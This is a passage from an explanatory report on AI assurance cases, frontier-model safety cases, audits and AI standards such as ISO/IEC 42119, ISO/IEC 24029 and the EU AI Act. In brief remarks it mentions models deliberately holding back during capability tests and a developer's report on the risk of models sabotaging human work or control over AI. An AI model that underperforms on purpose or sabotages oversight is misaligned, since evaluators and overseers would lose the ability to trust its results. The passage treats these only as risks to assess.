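In another project that Cofer describes, a verifier checked a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which was unintended. For a similar system, Collins built a runtime monitor that compares the network's plan with a conventional backup planner's and can switch to the backup. The engineers tried the monitor with a deliberately defective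 network. In an assurance case, the verifier's result would be a defeater for the claim that the network is safe, and the monitor would be part of the response to that defeater.

### Safety cases for frontier models

SMIRK and the bearing network each do one job. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, can do thousands, including some that its developers did not plan. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why the traditional kind of safety case does not fit such models well:

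- Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list all the hazards in advance.
- Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against.
- Companies often build products on a model that belongs to someone else, who may change it without notice.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to classify the parts of an assurance case. A claim can assert a property, set a limit or describe what a model can do. An argument can, for example, demonstrate something directly, compare the system with another, or weigh risks. Evidence can come from seven sources, including experiments, experts, records of use and formal methods. The categories may overlap, and the proposal combines them into reusable templates.

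Some assurance cases argue that the model cannot do something harmful, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is that it fails tests of tasks an attacker would have to manage. Possible defeaters are that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, that the model held back, or that someone later gives it better tools. Developers can no longer use this argument once their models improve enough to pass the tests.

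When there is no right answer, an assurance case can be based on a comparison between the system and what it replaces. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Experts may disagree about the best bid, but the claim can be that the system does no worse than existing practice. However, nobody may have checked how good existing practice is. Even if the error rates are equal, the errors may differ in kind. Ten human panels are unlikely to all be prejudiced against small firms, but a single AI system with that prejudice could apply it to every bid in the country.

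Because models change, Lee and colleagues want developers to link claims to continuing measurements. If the refund assistant got a new model version, the shop would have to recheck the claim of one false refund in 10,000 conversations, but the proof about the monitor would still hold. The shop would first have to notice the change, which is difficult if its supplier does not announce it.

Developers of frontier models already publish documents that contain parts of such a case. A system card describes a model and its test results, and a risk report argues for a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it could not rule this out.

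In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or control over AI. It concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. The evidence came from tests of the models' behavior and capabilities, and from the company's monitoring of their use. Neither company's conclusion rests on a formal proof about the model. The uncertainty is also expressed mostly in words, so readers may interpret "very low" quite differently.

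### Who checks the case?

The people who know a system best are usually those who built it, and they have reasons to want it approved. SMIRK's team dealt with this by having one company lead the development of the model and engineers from another company, who had taken no part in the development, lead the verification. Reviewers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements and the data specification line by line. They found two missing requirements: SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

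But all of these people belonged to the same project, and neither they nor the journal's reviewers resolved the difference between the 1% and 3% limits. Outsiders can find it because the team published its requirements and detailed results. They could not have found it in a summary that reported only "all requirements met". This openness also made industrial partners so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge weakens the work.

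Regulators can have mixed roles as well. EASA oversees aviation safety, and it produced ForMuLA with Collins, a manufacturer that wants to certify such systems. EASA presents the project as a way to identify methods that could show compliance with its own objectives. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among Collins' goals. A regulator can learn a great deal from such a partnership, and the study states its limits, but it is not an independent assessment of Collins' network.

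Outside evaluators of frontier models depend on developers for access. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests such models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and agreed with its overall conclusion, though not with every argument. Anthropic published the report with this review and another by an internal team. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI let it see the model's full reasoning and answered questions about training. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Under such an arrangement, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator was free to publish everything it found, even if its evidence is excellent.

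Lee and colleagues propose a more formal division of labour, in which developers would build the case and a government body or an accredited third party would check that it is complete and consistent, and that the evidence is genuine. A shared registry would keep the approved versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

Audits can also differ in how much the auditors take on trust. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, which would require further technical development. With such a scale, a company that said it had passed an audit would also have to say how thoroughly the auditors had been able to investigate.

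For the refund assistant, an auditor who reads the shop's report could check whether the argument makes sense. One who can also run the assistant could repeat the tests, and one with access to payment records could check whether the shop left out any false refunds. To rule out deception, the auditor would need to confirm that the records are complete and that customers get the same version of the assistant that the auditor tested.

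### Bias and confidence

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will search for supporting reasons and may overlook evidence of danger.

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have revealed the danger of fire.

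SMIRK's results suggest how this can happen on a smaller scale. The published results include the figures for the construction worker, but the argument required only that the average be within the limit, and it was. This may have been an oversight, and the team did look closely at children. Neither example shows that safety cases cause more bias than other methods would. People can also fill in a checklist without thinking, and a checklist gives reviewers no argument to challenge.

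The usual reply to Leveson's criticism is to make searching for defeaters part of the work. A separate team can try to write a case that the system is unsafe, using the same evidence. For SMIRK, that team would have looked for the group of pedestrians with the most misses and the scenario with the worst collision. This helps only if the team has enough time and access, and if its members do not suffer for finding problems.

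It is also hard to say how much confidence a complete case justifies. Suppose a case needs ten sub-claims to be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, their confidence in the whole case should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all the doubts come from the same source, such as the realism of a simulator, their confidence can be as high as 95%. If no two sub-claims can fail together, it should be only 50%. Assessors rarely know which of these applies, and the 95% figures are often guesses.

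Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters had mostly shown that a method gave a plausible answer in one example, and Graydon and Holloway found other examples where the answers were implausible.

Assessors can still attach numbers to the parts of a case that allow it, such as a failure rate from random tests, and list the remaining doubts in words. For SMIRK, the list would include the missed construction worker, the car that hardly slowed down and the simplified radar signatures. Unlike an overall confidence of 60%, each entry points the team to a next step: add road workers to the training data, examine the weak braking, and repeat the tests with better signatures.

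## What do standards and regulators ask for, and what do they leave open?

The clinic's supplier might say that its triage assistant complies with international standards. How much this means depends on which standards they are, who checked, and what the law attaches to compliance. Many international standards for AI come from a joint committee of two organisations, ISO and IEC, in which national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a standard can gain force in several ways:

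- A team adopts it as good advice.
- A customer writes it into a contract, so that ignoring it becomes a breach.
- An outside body audits a company against it and issues a certificate.
- A law treats compliance with it as evidence that a product is legal.

European product law relies heavily on standards. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and the EU's Official Journal lists. If a product follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way. In the US, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets companies use substantial compliance with a NIST risk management framework as part of a defence.

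### Standards for a company and standards for a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it has a policy for AI, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor can check that these processes exist and staff follow them, and then issue a certificate. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had one.

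The certificate covers the company, not any particular product. The clinic's supplier could hold one and still sell an assistant that misses 10% of urgent messages, if it had assessed and accepted that risk. Someone has to test the assistant to find its miss rate, and other standards cover how to do that.

### Testing by risk

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from November 2025, applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) tells teams to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and choose tests accordingly. The clinic's team might worry that the assistant misses urgent messages in Spanish. This is likely if the training data contain few such messages, and the consequences could be severe. The team would check how well the data represent Spanish speakers and test the model on Spanish messages separately. It would give much less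 attention to a wrong colour on the settings page.

Software testing usually starts with single units of code, moves on to their integration and the whole system, and ends with acceptance by the customer. The specification adds tests of the data and tests of the model, typically between the unit and integration tests. It also calls for teams to repeat the model tests while the system is in service.

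The specification's firm requirements are about procedure. Teams must run and document their tests as the older series prescribes, and they must determine an appropriate treatment for each risk that testing can address. The teams decide what is appropriate, and sometimes they simply accept the risk. ISO/IEC sells the full text for 159 Swiss francs. The free sample ends before the details of the data tests, model tests and coverage measures, so a customer whose supplier cites the specification has to buy it to read them.

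### Proof, simulation and evaluation

A companion document, 42119-3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC put a draft to a vote in July 2025, but it went back to the committee in October. A second draft reached the formal approval stage in February 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft describes formal verification as a process in which a team writes a formal specification, builds a mathematical model of the system, checks the model with a verification tool and then monitors the real system. The draft explains abstract interpretation, constraint solving and model checking, which searches a system's possible states for a path to a violation. It recommends simulation for systems such as cars and surgical robots, because a simulator can safely produce rare and dangerous situations.

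The chapter on processes has about seven pages on formal methods and only one on evaluation, although evaluation is the main source of evidence about language models. Annexes add material on benchmarking, explanations and calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right.

Some of the draft's advice could mislead a user. The draft describes soundness as the ability to "correctly identify all valid behaviours", but a verifier that approved everything would meet that description. Two sentences later it gives the usual definition, which rules out such a verifier.

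If a solver cannot settle a property, the draft also advises strengthening the precondition or the postcondition until it can. A stronger precondition covers fewer inputs. In the two-input network from the hand calculation, the linear bound *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2 could not prove that *y* is at most 2.5. If the team restricts *x*₁ to at most 0.5, the same bound proves the claim, but the proof leaves out a quarter of the original inputs. The team then has to settle those inputs separately or state the narrower claim. The second draft, which ISO/IEC (2026) lists with the same scope, may have corrected these passages.

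### Standards for robustness

The 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview from 2021. Part 2, a full international standard since August 2023, covers formal methods. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) distinguishes four kinds of property:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. Local robustness is an example.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. The limit of ten hours on changes in the bearing's estimated life is a requirement of this kind.
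- **Relevance** is the order in which inputs influence the output. An engineer might check that a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels and not by the road.
- **Reachability** concerns which states a system can get into when the network controls it, for example whether two aircraft can collide.

To check sensitivity, a user must define the set of inputs and the largest acceptable variation, since the standard supplies neither. It acknowledges that local properties are easier to specify than global ones but give no guarantee beyond the tested sample. For relevance, it acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether the basis for a network's output is sound, and suggests they could vote.

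Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on it closed in April 2026. The December 2025 text (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes two main ways to measure robustness. A tester can compare a system's performance under normal and difficult conditions, or make a particular change to the input, such as swapping neighbouring letters, and count how often the output changes when it should not. The team must set a limit in advance and justify it. The system counts as robust if the result is below that limit.

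This rule does not account for chance. Suppose the clinic's assistant misses 15 of 1,000 urgent messages, and 23 of the same messages after testers add typing errors. The miss rate has risen by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the clinic's limit of 1 point, so the assistant passes. But if it missed ten messages it had caught before and caught two it had missed, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the true rise may well be above the limit.

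The draft also lets a team set the limit during development instead of at the start, taking a baseline measurement into account. A team that already knows its system loses 3 points could then set the limit at 4. The team must document its reasons, so a reviewer can at least question them.

### What evidence do different industries accept?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. An example is the light barrier that stops a factory press when a hand comes too close. IEC 61508, the general standard, limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At the strictest level, a function in continuous use must fail this way less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard mainly recommends development methods, including formal methods at the stricter levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults, except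 at the lowest level.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, considers whether existing safety standards can cover an AI technology fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It also considers what the AI does. A network that counts the parts a press has finished and cannot affect the press needs little safety evidence beyond a demonstration of that separation. A network that decides when to stop the press needs far more, and one option is to let a conventional monitor override it. The report contains no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

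ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that fall short even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that misses people in fog. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the learned component, manages the data, tests the component and plans how to monitor it on the road. It then combines the evidence in an assurance argument, much as the developers of SMIRK did. The manufacturer also has to decide how much remaining error is acceptable and defend that choice.

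Aviation has the strictest rules for conventional code. Under the software standard DO-178C, developers trace code to requirements and test every requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program starts a descent when *A* and *B* are both true, the tests have to show that changing *A* alone can change the decision, and the same for *B*. These rules don't carry over to a neural network, because nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement and a few inputs may run all the code.

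In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance". This means showing that their data represent the operational domain, that they controlled the training process, that the model performs well on independent data, and that small changes do not disrupt it. Formal methods can provide some of this evidence, as EASA found in its study with Collins. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, sets out a development process for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Neither document covers models that keep learning in flight.

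In all three fields, a good test score is not enough, and a proof about the network is optional. Aviation prescribes the most about how developers work. The road-vehicle document leaves more for the manufacturer to justify, and the functional-safety report gives engineers a strong reason to keep the network out of the safety function.

### The EU AI Act and its missing standards

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figures. Providers must test against measures and thresholds they define beforehand. The Act relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail.

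These standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days later.

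| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products |

The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but the shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The clinic's compliance deadline depends on how the Act classifies its assistant. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a standalone high-risk use, which would make the deadline December 2027. If the assistant is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, the deadline would be August 2028.

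The first of the new standards is EN 18286, announced in July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. A company that wants to rely on the standard should check its entry in the Official Journal, since the legal presumption depends on that entry.

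Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 applies to an organisation, but its purpose is narrower. Adam Leon Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product-safety law. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore doesn't show that a company meets the Act. Following EN 18286 doesn't show that a particular model is accurate enough either, and the standards meant to cover accuracy, robustness and data were still unfinished in October 2026.

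People affected by these standards can see little of how they are written. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Access to the finished texts has also been disputed. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

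### NIST's approach

NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary. Since 2025 it has been writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it passes to standards organisations to speed up their work. In July 2025 it published an outline of one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The outline describes a general framework for choosing objectives, measures and methods to suit each situation, but it does not set passing scores. Like NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, such a framework can make results easier to compare, but the customer still has to decide whether a result is good enough.

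### What users still have to decide

None of the general documents on testing sets a maximum error rate. The clinic chose to accept missing 2% of urgent messages, but another clinic could accept 5% and follow the same standards just as carefully.

A team can document every test correctly and still run too few. For example, a clinic may require its AI assistant to miss no more than 2% of urgent messages. If the assistant misses none of 50 urgent messages in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 6%. To support the 2% limit, the team needs to test about 150 urgent messages without a miss.

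The 24029 standard explains how to state a property but does not list which properties to prove for a given product. Robustness to tiny input changes is much quicker to prove than robustness to larger ones, as the ACAS Xu networks showed. A developer could therefore prove only the former and report it as "formally verified robustness" without saying whether real sensor errors are that small.

**What happens after an update?** If a model keeps learning, the draft on statistical methods requires teams to reassess it on both old and new data, as often as the risk justifies. It also recommends checking a model when it moves to hardware that rounds numbers differently. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial. Neither text gives a general measure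 of how much a model can change before earlier evidence about it no longer applies.

**How should anyone assess a general-purpose model?** Under the robustness standard, users are expected to describe the possible inputs by clear, bounded attributes, such as maximum sentence length for a language task. This makes the set of inputs finite but doesn't show what people will ask. Other parts of the 42119 series cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and systems that generate text from prompts. As of October 2026, however, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research notes.

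Reachability is the most relevant property for agents, because it covers a series of actions. But checking it requires a model of the environment, which for the refund assistant includes its customers. The draft on statistical methods warns that sampled sequences can miss the ones that lead to failure. It recommends the approach only when the space of possible outputs is small enough, and an agent that writes free text has an enormous one. The shop can avoid part of this problem by proving a property of its monitor, but no document in the series specifies which rules the monitor should enforce.

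### Should standards settle these questions now?

Fixed requirements would stop suppliers from choosing limits that their own products already meet. They would also help buyers such as the clinic, which has no statisticians. The legal duties will take effect whether or not the details are ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies access to standards before the high-risk rules apply, because standards translate legal requirements into concrete processes. If the remaining standards are late again, each provider will have to decide what counts as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, and authorities in different countries may disagree.

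The history of neuron coverage is a good argument for waiting. Researchers proposed it in 2017, and a committee could easily have made 90% coverage a requirement a year or two later. Developers would then have spent money raising a number that later studies found to be a poor guide to finding errors. Standards are also slow to change. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first European standard, and in that time language models changed from chatbots into agents that can work on a task for hours.

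A single number would also be wrong for many uses. A 2% miss rate may be too high for urgent medical messages but is excellent for a spam filter. How much harm is acceptable is partly a political question, so it is harder to justify leaving it to a technical committee. However, some outside groups can comment on drafts. Smith lists 17 partner and liaison organisations in the European committee, including trade unions and equality bodies.

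*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly gave the EU more time. The delay gives standards bodies a chance to finish their work, but it doesn't settle which measures predict failures.

The case for standard reporting rules is stronger than the case for standard numerical limits. A standard could require every supplier to set its limits before testing, state the number of independent tests, give a confidence bound, report the weakest subgroup and identify the exact version it tested. These rules rest on well-established statistics and would remain useful if the preferred measures changed. The draft on statistical robustness already requires teams to set limits in advance and justify them. Numerical limits could follow in fields where people understand the harm well, as they did in aviation. For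 the clinic, medical regulators would set a limit on missed emergencies, since they can weigh the danger of a delay against the burden of false alarms.
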